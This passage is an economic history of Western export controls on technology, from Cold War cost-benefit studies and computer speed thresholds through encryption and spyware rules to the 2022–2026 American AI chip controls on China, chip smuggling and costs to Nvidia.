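| Medium | 4.4 |
| High | 1.0 |

Finan wrote that lost sales were greatest for the least sensitive goods and smallest for the most sensitive. His own scores also show the smallest losses for the most sensitive goods, but the largest for the middle group. Buyers of the most advanced equipment often had no other supplier and would put up with American paperwork, while buyers of ordinary computers or instruments could choose among several suppliers. Goods in the middle group also had foreign rivals, and they faced stricter checks on who would use them and more trouble over re-export.

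Most of the security benefit came from the top group, which made up only about 6 percent of licensed trade. A control does more for security if the product is militarily important and Soviet engineers cannot buy it elsewhere, and products in the top group met both conditions most often. The other 94 percent of trade accounted for most of the cost.

Officials spent longer on applications for riskier countries, but among Western destinations they spent about as long on low-sensitivity goods as on sensitive ones. A third of applications were for goods in the least sensitive group, and officials had refused none of these in the panel's sample of about 1,600 cases. Ending the review of that third would have lost almost nothing, unless the expectation of a check was deterring exporters with something to hide.

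### What the Pentagon thought the controls were worth

The main attempt to value the benefits was the 1985 Defense Department study of 79 militarily important licence applications. Its experts estimated that the refusals had prevented Soviet savings of $0.5–1 billion a year, spread over 13 years, and had spared the United States and its allies about the same amount in extra defence spending. Compared with Finan's $9.3 billion, these figures suggest that the controls cost at least nine times what they were worth.

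The National Academies panel doubted even these figures because nobody had checked whether Soviet buyers could get the goods elsewhere or use them well. The panel asked the Pentagon for the data behind the estimates but did not receive it. It also found nothing in the study's text to support the study's most quoted claim, that Soviet acquisitions cost the West $20–50 billion a year.

Supporters of the controls kept using that claim. Lichenstein repeated it in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and argued that exporters exaggerated their losses. He pointed out that the government had refused only $58.2 million of exports on national security grounds in 1984, less than 0.03 percent of the total. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames refusals, but they were a minor item in Finan's estimate. Most of the losses he estimated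 came from orders that customers never placed, which don't appear in licensing records.

Lichenstein also defended the re-export rules by arguing that the allies enforced their own controls badly, citing the Toshiba Machine case. He was right about Japan and Norway, but the re-export rules were already in force when Toshiba Machine shipped its milling machines, and they did not prevent the sale.

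Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who oversaw export controls, dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties" because executives from companies such as Hewlett-Packard and General Electric sat on it. His objection has some merit, since such companies stood to gain from looser rules. But a former Air Force chief of staff led the panel, and its members included a former defence secretary and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA who had helped start the campaign for stricter controls in 1982.

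The two estimates are hard to compare because both are rough and they cover largely different parts of the system. The Pentagon's experts estimated the value of refusing direct sales to the Soviet bloc, which a system shared by all the allies would also have refused. Finan mostly measured the cost of rules that went beyond such a system. Those rules were meant to stop diversion through friendly countries, as in the smuggling of the VAX computers, and the Pentagon's study did not estimate the value of doing so. The United States could therefore in principle have kept nearly all of the benefits the Pentagon counted while avoiding much of the cost Finan measured.

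### Lost sales and economic loss

Another reason not to compare the $9.3 billion directly with the benefits is that lost sales are a poor measure of what a country loses, as Elwell (2000) explains in *Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report. If a company loses a $1 million export order because of a licensing delay, the engineers and machines that would have filled it still exist, and they will usually make something else that sells for a little less. The country loses the difference, which is much smaller than $1 million. It also loses a little because a country that exports less can eventually afford fewer imports.

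Elwell looked at studies of other trade policies to see how large that difference usually is. For broad agreements among many countries, national income changed by up to 35 percent of the change in exports. The figure was typically 10 to 20 percent for measures that one country took alone, and about 5 percent for American sanctions against a few small economies. He applied the full range, 5 to 35 percent, to the economist J. David Richardson's estimate that export controls were costing $10 billion to $40 billion a year in sales, published in *Sizing up U.S. export disincentives* (Institute for International Economics, 1993). This gave an economic loss of $0.5 billion to $14 billion a year, most likely $2–4 billion. Even the highest figure was about 0.2 percent of American output in 1995.

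Elwell's method also works on Finan's numbers. Finan measured rules that the United States applied alone, so the 10 to 20 percent range fits best, and it turns his $7.3 billion of lost sales into a loss of $0.7–1.5 billion. The $0.5 billion for administration should count in full, because the staff who filled in the forms could have done other productive work. The annual cost to the country then comes to about $1.2–2 billion. That is still more than the Pentagon's estimate of the benefit, but the two are close enough that an error in either could reverse the order.

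Finan, by contrast, doubled the lost exports to account for what the workers and suppliers would have spent, added smaller effects, and estimated a loss of $17.1 billion in national output. This is reasonable if the workers would otherwise have been idle but too high if they would soon have found other jobs, so it fits the first year or so after a lost sale better than the long run.

For the companies concerned, lost sales remain the right measure. An instrument maker that loses a tenth of its exports is no better off because its engineers have moved to another firm. Lost sales can also slow the leader's own progress by reducing research spending, but Finan's estimate of that reduction was only 1 to 2 percent of the total in the five industries most affected. Unless it went on for decades, a cut of that size could hardly have shortened a technological lead of several years by more than a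 few weeks or months. Elwell doubted long-run effects generally, since American income per person had grown at a steady 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, through many changes in trade policy.

Later work suggests that Finan's estimate of the rate of loss was about right for the period, and that the rate then fell. Richardson and Sundaram's *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives* (2013) estimates that controls reduced American high-tech exports by roughly 5 percent in the early 1990s and by slightly over 1 percent in the mid-to-late 2000s. Finan's $5.9 billion was also about 5 percent of the trade he covered, both licensed and unlicensed, though the two calculations cover different sets of goods. Richardson and Sundaram think exporters learned to shift towards customers and products that faced fewer controls.

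### The 1991 verdict on acting alone

A second panel, in the National Academies' *The Impact of Export Controls on U.S. Industry* (1991), concluded that the economic damage had come "almost entirely" from the ways American controls went beyond those of the allies. It listed the re-export rules, the controls on American-owned companies abroad and on foreign goods with American parts, the slower licensing, and the tougher enforcement. The panel thought these unilateral controls did little to limit what the Soviet bloc could get, except where the United States was practically the only supplier. It wanted to abolish them, apart from rare cases in which a control would work on its own or would soon lead other countries to follow.

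Finan's estimate can't prove the panel's "almost entirely", because he set out to measure only the cost of unilateral controls. But the panel's reasoning is sound for trade in the West, since a buyer gains nothing by switching suppliers when they all have the same rules. The allies all lost some sales to the East because of shared controls, but European firms sold far more there and would have borne most of that loss.

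The panel was more cautious about computers. It found no good figures for what the controls had cost the American computer and chip industries, and judged that they were at most a secondary cause of those industries' declining position. The controls had done American computer firms no harm while everyone needed American components. But by 1991 buyers could find parts for quite powerful machines in many countries, and a few weeks' delay or doubt about future supplies could lose an American firm the sale.

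The panel also thought the government had been too slow to lift controls on products that had become ordinary. In June 1990 CoCom cut the number of controlled categories by about a third and agreed to write a shorter "core list", but it kept the existing limits for supercomputers. Those limits had hardly changed for years, and some desktop workstations had become fast enough to exceed them.

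## 1994–2013: Wassenaar, faster ordinary computers and encryption

CoCom's members closed it in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 with 33 members and much weaker rules. Governments then used those rules, and stricter American ones, to try to limit the spread of fast computers, chipmaking machines, encryption software and finally spyware.

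### What Wassenaar members promise

Wassenaar's members promise to control exports of the goods on a common list, to avoid sales that they themselves judge would destabilise a region, and to tell one another about some of the licences they grant or refuse. Unlike CoCom's members, they cannot veto one another's sales. Wassenaar also lacks a "no undercut" rule, which would require members to turn away a buyer whom another member had recently refused.

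Wassenaar's members also exchange little information about their exports. The General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found in *Rapid Advances in China's Semiconductor Industry* (2002) that members shared no export information on 76 percent of the listed items, including 97 percent of the electronic ones. They reported approved sales of the more sensitive goods twice a year, but with too little detail to show what a country was accumulating.

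The founders named no adversary because they no longer had one in common. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, most of them worried about disruptive states such as North Korea and Iran. They disagreed even about Iran, which Russia's representative told the American auditors Moscow considered a "normal country." As Russia's relations with the West worsened, it held up changes to the lists and used the shared information to gather intelligence. China remained outside, and the members never agreed to treat it as a target.

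### The speed limit for computers

American and Japanese officials had coordinated their controls on supercomputers since 1984, when Japanese firms were beginning to rival American ones. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure, composite theoretical performance, which gives a computer's theoretical speed in millions of operations a second (Mtops). Officials could calculate it from the hardware's specifications without running any software, so they could sort machines quickly, but it was a poor guide to how well a machine would do a particular job.

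Governments had to keep raising the limit:

| From | Limit in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1984 | About 100 |
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers in countries such as Russia and China, 7,000 for civilian buyers there |

The changes usually came late. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian maker of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers). An employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The administration then proposed raising it to 2,000 Mtops but settled with Japan on 1,500.

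*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) explains that ordinary machines had become so fast because workstation makers had begun putting several standard microprocessors into one computer. Within three years, the performance of such machines had grown about a hundredfold. A customer could buy a small version below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors later without telling the maker.

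Countries that faced restrictions on buying supercomputers used the same method. In 1986 India's weather bureau received an American Cray under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers disliked those conditions and the price, so they linked Intel and British chips that anyone could buy. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, the first supercomputer from a developing country. By 1995 more than 30 Param systems were in use, including some in Canada, Germany and Russia.

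### A test for thresholds

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the 1995 study to find out where the limit should be. Its authors reasoned that controlling computers makes sense only if some important military problems need fast machines, some hostile countries could use them, and governments can keep track of them. A sensible threshold must therefore satisfy this condition:

> performance anyone can obtain < threshold ≤ performance that important military uses need

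If the threshold is below the performance anyone can obtain, officials require licenses for computers they cannot control, but if it is above what important military uses need, computers capable of those uses can be exported without a license.

To find the left side, the authors looked for the fastest machine that governments could no longer track. Small machines that sell by the thousand through independent dealers, and that owners can upgrade themselves, are the hardest to track. The authors assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after its maker first ships it, when second-hand ones start to circulate. For the right side, they asked people who did military computing to name the smallest machine that would do each job.

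In mid-1995 the fastest computer that export controls could not contain ran at about 4,200 Mtops. Military uses that needed a faster machine started at around 7,000 Mtops, with another group starting at 10,000. The limit in force, 1,500 Mtops, failed the test because anyone could obtain a machine almost three times as fast. A limit of 7,000 passed, and it would still pass in 1996, when the fastest uncontrollable computer was expected to reach 4,800.

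For 1997 they expected 7,600. A limit of 7,000 would then fail, and the uses at that level, such as developing underwater sound sensors, could no longer be controlled. The next group, which included detailed military weather forecasts, would allow a threshold between 7,600 and 10,000. But growth from 4,200 to 7,600 in two years is about 35 percent a year, and at that pace ordinary machines would pass 10,000 during 1998.

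The computing power that a given problem needs tends to fall as programs improve, so old uses never moved out of reach of ordinary computers as those got faster. But new uses that needed the most powerful computers kept appearing. A planned system for detecting submarines with several lines of towed sensors would have needed at least 120,000 Mtops. A valid threshold could therefore exist for many years while protecting a shrinking share of military computing. Many of the roughly 600 research and testing uses in the study needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Designing a first nuclear weapon and much codebreaking were already possible on uncontrollable machines.

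This calculation mostly left out linked computers. Many organisations had workstations that stood idle at night, and for many tasks about 16 of them on a network could match a much more expensive machine. A single speed limit could not account for how much a network's performance depended on the task. Networks did well when each computer could work on its own part of a problem, and badly when the computers had to exchange data constantly, as in weather forecasting.

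### Did the limits on computers buy time?

The most detailed objection came from the General Accounting Office's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It found that the 1995 study had no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. For example, the study's estimate of how many units there must be before a maker loses track of them ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not examine what hostile countries could do with the machines, which was part of its assignment. The researchers said the government did not collect the data.

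The auditors also found few other suppliers. American companies dominated sales abroad, and their only worldwide competitors were three Japanese firms. A German and a British firm sold mainly in Europe. Japan, Germany and Britain all had similar export controls. Russia, China and India could build fast computers, but only in small numbers and with less power, and observers put Russia 3 to 10 years behind. On this evidence, Russian and Chinese buyers could not easily get machines above 2,000 Mtops from anyone else.

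The two sides were partly measuring different things. The auditors counted foreign makers, while Goodman and his co-authors were mostly thinking of American machines that dealers resold or owners upgraded. The auditors asked government agencies for cases of illegal upgrading and received none. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because China did not allow American officials to inspect exported computers before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to. Seventeen American computers did reach a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export laws and paid $8.5 million.

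A 1998 study by the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, gives the defenders of the controls better support. The department judged that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions, because designers would then rely on simulation. It also judged that India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might make good use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops. But by the 1995 estimates, machines of that speed were already beyond control.

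If the two-year assumption is about right, a strict control on the new multiprocessor workstations would have kept a determined buyer from getting a given computing speed for about two years after the first sale. The delay might have been shorter, since makers often sold 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime total in those two years. It would have been longer for true supercomputers, which cost over $10 million, sold in tens of units and needed the maker's engineers to install them.

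After the 1996 changes, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found that the controls were still workable, "although much weaker than in the past." That study provided much of the basis for further changes in 1999. By December 2000, the General Accounting Office had concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that controlling individual machines could not stop a country from linking many slower ones.

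Ordinary computers then passed the old limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. In 1995, exporting even a 6,000-Mtops computer would have required a licence for almost every country except the closest American allies.

### Foreign firms build China's chip factories

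Controls on the machines that make chips should have been easier to enforce, since few firms sell them and a factory needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. Engineers judge a factory by its feature size, the width of the smallest parts it can put on a chip. Smaller features allow more components and more powerful chips, and each standard reduction counts as a new generation. The General Accounting Office's 2002 review compared the best Chinese and American factories, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre):

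| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The auditors concluded that China's lag had fallen from 7–10 years to 2 years or less. Their own table suggests a lag of 2 to 3 years, since Chinese factories reached 0.18 microns in 2001 or 2002 and American ones had done so by 1999. The lower figure relies on experts who thought the newest Chinese factories could adjust their equipment to make finer chips than it was designed for.

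The gap narrowed because foreign companies built and ran the factories. Of China's eight newest large plants, five were joint ventures with firms such as NEC of Japan and Philips of the Netherlands, and foreign investors owned the other three outright. The Chinese government offered free land and low taxes, and the foreign firms trained Chinese staff. The Soviet memory plant at Yerevan had failed after its Japanese supplier handed it over, but a foreign owner in Shanghai had a strong reason to keep its plant working because it had invested its own money.

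China's experience weakens the argument that export controls could have delayed Soviet chipmaking only a little. It suggests that open trade can greatly improve a communist country's factories if foreign firms come with the machines. But China had already introduced market reforms that the Soviet Union lacked for most of its history, so it is an imperfect guide to how Soviet factories would have responded to open trade.

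American officials had tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that this was their policy, although Commerce's comments on the draft review described the practice. The departments had published no such rule and had not done the studies that might have justified it. Between 1997 and 2000 they reviewed almost $1.6 billion of licence applications to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and refused only about half a percent by value.

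When the United States did refuse a sale, another Wassenaar member could make it. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a research institute in Hebei a machine for making specialised chips used in missiles and satellites. Aixtron of Germany sold the institute an equivalent machine. Another American firm, ETEC, lost a Shanghai order to a Swedish competitor in 2001 because its licence took too long. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell the same customer a more advanced model. The United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

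These controls probably delayed China's best factories by months at most, and only for a few machines. The Defense Department disputed how far China had come, citing a press release from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and a study that used 1997 data. The auditors had better evidence on what the plants could make, because they had visited factories and spoken to SMIC's managers in 2001.

Their measure still missed much of China's weakness in chipmaking. In a 2008 update, *Challenges with Commerce's Validated End-User Program*, the same agency, by then called the Government Accountability Office, found SMIC one generation behind American firms, at 65 nanometres against 45 (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron). But 82 percent of China's production capacity made chips four to seven generations old, and only about 7 percent was within a generation of the best. Nearly 97 percent of its chipmaking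 equipment, by value, came from foreign suppliers. China made no lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the silicon. ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) still described China's share of the world chip market as "quite modest."

This dependence gives some support to the case for controls, because a country that buys its best machines abroad can lose access to them, as China later did. But American licensing did little to create the dependence in these years, since it let most of the machines through.

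The military benefit is also uncertain. The F-22, then the newest American fighter, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make in 2002. Defence experts told the auditors that Chinese weapons makers had more trouble getting complicated systems to work together than obtaining chips. Keeping the newest chipmaking equipment out of China would have had little effect on that problem.

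### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper with no better method must try every possible key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until the end of 1996, American law treated most encryption products as munitions. Exporters applied to the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency, the body that intercepts foreign communications. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

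The linked computers that undermined the speed limit also made 40-bit keys useless against a serious attacker. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

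Stopping people abroad from using longer keys was almost impossible. The American government had published a 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, in 1977, and competent programmers anywhere could write software for it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Some were written in direct response to the American rules. An Australian programmer gave away Fortify, a program that upgraded the export version of Netscape to full-strength encryption.

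The rules also had a gap for printed code. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. Source code is the text that programmers write, so anyone with the book could type it in. In 1997, supporters of Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, used this gap to print its source code as a set of books, ship them legally to Europe, and scan them back into a computer there. American customs officials had investigated the program's author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years after copies spread over the internet, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

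Restricting the publication of encryption code also raised a constitutional problem. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own cipher, sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code could count as protected speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

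A program is much harder to hold back than a machine because, as the CIA's analysts had pointed out, even a novice can copy it at once. It is also easier to use, since a programmer with a published cipher needs only an ordinary computer, while building a chip factory requires experienced engineers and suppliers of pure materials.

The controls could affect the software that most people used without thinking about it. Companies such as Netscape and Microsoft were easy to find and had a lot to lose, so they obeyed. From 1995 to 2000 many foreign users had weak encryption because it came with their browser. The controls delayed strong encryption by up to five years for ordinary users, but by close to zero for anyone who cared enough to look for something better.

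How useful that time was depends on whose messages the National Security Agency wanted to read. Its defenders argued that criminals and foreign officials also use whatever comes with the computer, and that each year of weak default settings kept a great deal of traffic readable. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. A committee of the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, had partial access to the secret evidence through classified briefings given to 13 of its 16 members. In 1996 the committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the export rules in steps, starting by making products that used the 56-bit standard easy to export.

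The committee's evidence on cost was less definite. Encryption was often a small feature of a larger product, such as an office program, and a customer who wanted the feature might buy the whole product elsewhere. Plausible estimates of the affected market therefore ranged from the small trade in dedicated security products to a large part of American computer and software exports. Like Finan, the committee had to estimate orders that customers never placed. It also found that the controls weakened some products sold at home, because some companies did not want to maintain two versions and sold Americans the weak one as well.

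The government moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules at the end of 1996 and then gradually raised the permitted key length. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review.

Many web servers still supported the weak ciphers after the rule ended. At the start of a secure connection, a browser and a web server agree on which cipher to use. Programmers had built the export ciphers into common server software so that it could talk to foreign browsers, and many operators never switched them off. In 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that exploited a fault in several browsers to make the two sides fall back on a 512-bit export key. This kind of key has to be much longer than a cipher key to give the same protection, and the researchers could break one within hours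 using about $100 of rented computing. In 2016 another group showed that an attack relying on 40-bit export ciphers threatened about a third of all secure web servers.

Operators fixed most of these servers quickly, and nobody has shown how many people lost data this way, so the harm is hard to estimate. Americans used the same servers, so it affected them as much as anyone else. It also came 15 years after the government had given up whatever advantage the weak ciphers provided, and nobody in the 1990s would have considered it when weighing the controls.

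### Spyware

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added surveillance tools to their control list. Britain had proposed controls on systems that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", which secretly takes data from a phone or computer, and France had proposed them for equipment used in large-scale monitoring of internet traffic. Both governments wanted to keep such tools from states that would use them against dissidents.

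Members applied the new entries at different speeds. The European Union's rules took effect at the end of 2014. The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, and security researchers objected that it would require licences for ordinary work, such as sharing details of a software flaw with a colleague abroad. The department dropped the draft, and American negotiators persuaded the other members to add exemptions in 2017. The United States adopted the controls in 2021, eight years after agreeing to them.

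Adopting the rules did not guarantee strict licensing either. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, a broad licence covering many countries. It withdrew the licence only in 2016, after leaked files revealed customers such as Sudan. Israel, home of the best-known spyware maker, NSO Group, follows the Wassenaar lists voluntarily without being a member, and its defence ministry approved NSO's exports.

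## 2018–2026: chip controls on China

The United States wrote its own rules to slow Chinese computing instead of relying on Wassenaar, and pressed the few countries whose firms matter most in chipmaking to follow them. These controls are the closest modern test of the Cold War findings. The best open-weight AI models come from Chinese companies, which have had to train them under these limits.

### What the rules cover

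In 2018 Congress gave the president broad, permanent power to control exports. The first Trump administration targeted individual companies, above all Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to China's whole advanced chip industry.

The rules restrict AI chips above certain performance limits, including the best from Nvidia, the leading American designer. They also cover high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly) and chipmaking machines, especially lithography machines. According to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, only ASML of the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese factories have to use older machines that print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive.

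Most of these goods come from outside the United States, so the controls depend on the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and lets Washington claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some American machinery or design software. Officials extended the rules in December 2024. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they can now cover a foreign product if a major component of the plant that made it contains a single American chip. European firms often ignored the American re-export rules in the 1980s, but a chipmaker that depends on American machines cannot easily do the same.

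The rules have been tightened and loosened several times:

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Lowered the chip limits and extended licensing to 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
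| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, reportedly in return for easier exports of Chinese minerals |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that, under the H200 licences, sales to China could not exceed half of equivalent American sales or delay American orders. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of licensing pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

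Beijing then held back its own approval because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them.

The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, deals with rented computing power. Chinese companies had been able to legally use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second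 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared its output with Nvidia's, using the H100, which first shipped in 2022, as the unit of computing power:

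| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which puts it about four years behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

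Memory is now the tightest limit. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 510,000 of the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei will have about an eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia and will get about a ninth as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing output.

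The clearest evidence that the controls caused some of this lag is that when Huawei lost its foreign suppliers, its next chip got worse in some respects. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, used South Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. For the next chip, the 950, Huawei had to rely much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Huawei cut the area of each processor from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's factories produce more defects and large chips are more likely to contain one. The first version of the 950 to go into production has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

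On paper, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 and has about 2.1 times the processor area. As a rough estimate, using the formula for turning a ratio into time, the difference in area accounts for log 2.1 ÷ log 6.75, or about 40 percent of the lag. That is roughly a year and a half out of four. Some of SMIC's weakness is older than the controls, so they did not cause all of that lag. But the lithography rules also keep SMIC from making its circuits as dense as TSMC's, which adds to the delay. Altogether, the controls plausibly account for one to three of the four years.

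Software accounts for part of the rest. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Their choices so far support this. WireScreen counts 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, two of them trained on Chinese chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance.

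The other complaint is about supply. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei moved some chips up in its schedule in September 2026 but admitted that it could not make enough. Its smaller rival Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* names SMIC's capacity and memory supply as the main obstacles.

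### China's share of the world's computing power

Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries together have only about 18 percent, although most of them could buy Nvidia's chips much more freely than China could. This suggests that China would have trailed far behind the United States even without controls. The comparison resembles the one between Soviet and Western European computer makers.

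Money is a large part of the reason, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Still, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that China's share of computing power had fallen over time, to just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That decline is consistent with the controls working, but also with American companies increasing their spending faster.

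### Smuggled chips

The 5 percent figure seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, so counting the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 percent.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first was to add up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The largest case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The second was to estimate the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and multiply it by the number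 each one sold.

The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year (CNAS 2025).

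China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though customs errors could explain some of it.

Chip smuggling into China resembles Soviet smuggling in some ways. Both relied on middlemen with companies in friendly countries. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, close to the premium Soviet buyers paid. Smuggling also grew when the rules became stricter. Dealers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China in about three months of 2025, while the H20 was off the market.

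Soviet engineers often needed only one machine to copy, or a few to cut propellers, whereas AI developers need tens of thousands of chips. Smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power, which is a lot if the aim was to keep all the chips out, but little compared with what American companies have. All the chips smuggled through 2025 had about as much computing power in total as one American AI company, xAI, owned at the time.

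Beijing's own policy may have affected China's chip supply as much as smuggling did in 2026. An H200 does at least as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong were equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. American controls did not directly cause that part of the shortage, although Beijing might have been less eager to do without Nvidia if Washington had never cut China off.

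### What the controls cost Nvidia

Nvidia's sales to China give some idea of the cost. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, or more than $1 billion a month. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about $0.8 billion a month, and it expected no such sales the next quarter.

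These figures don't show that Nvidia lost a billion dollars a month. It had already been paid for some of the smuggled chips when they left for Malaysia or Singapore. More importantly, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to another customer. The condition that Chinese sales must not delay American orders makes sense only if chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a way to work out when a sale to China would take chips away from American buyers. During such a shortage, refusing a Chinese order mostly changes who gets the chip, but Nvidia loses revenue if it has chips to spare.

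Stock prices don't help much in measuring the cost either. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model trained on relatively few chips. Investors were reacting to the possibility that AI would need less hardware, not to a new export rule.

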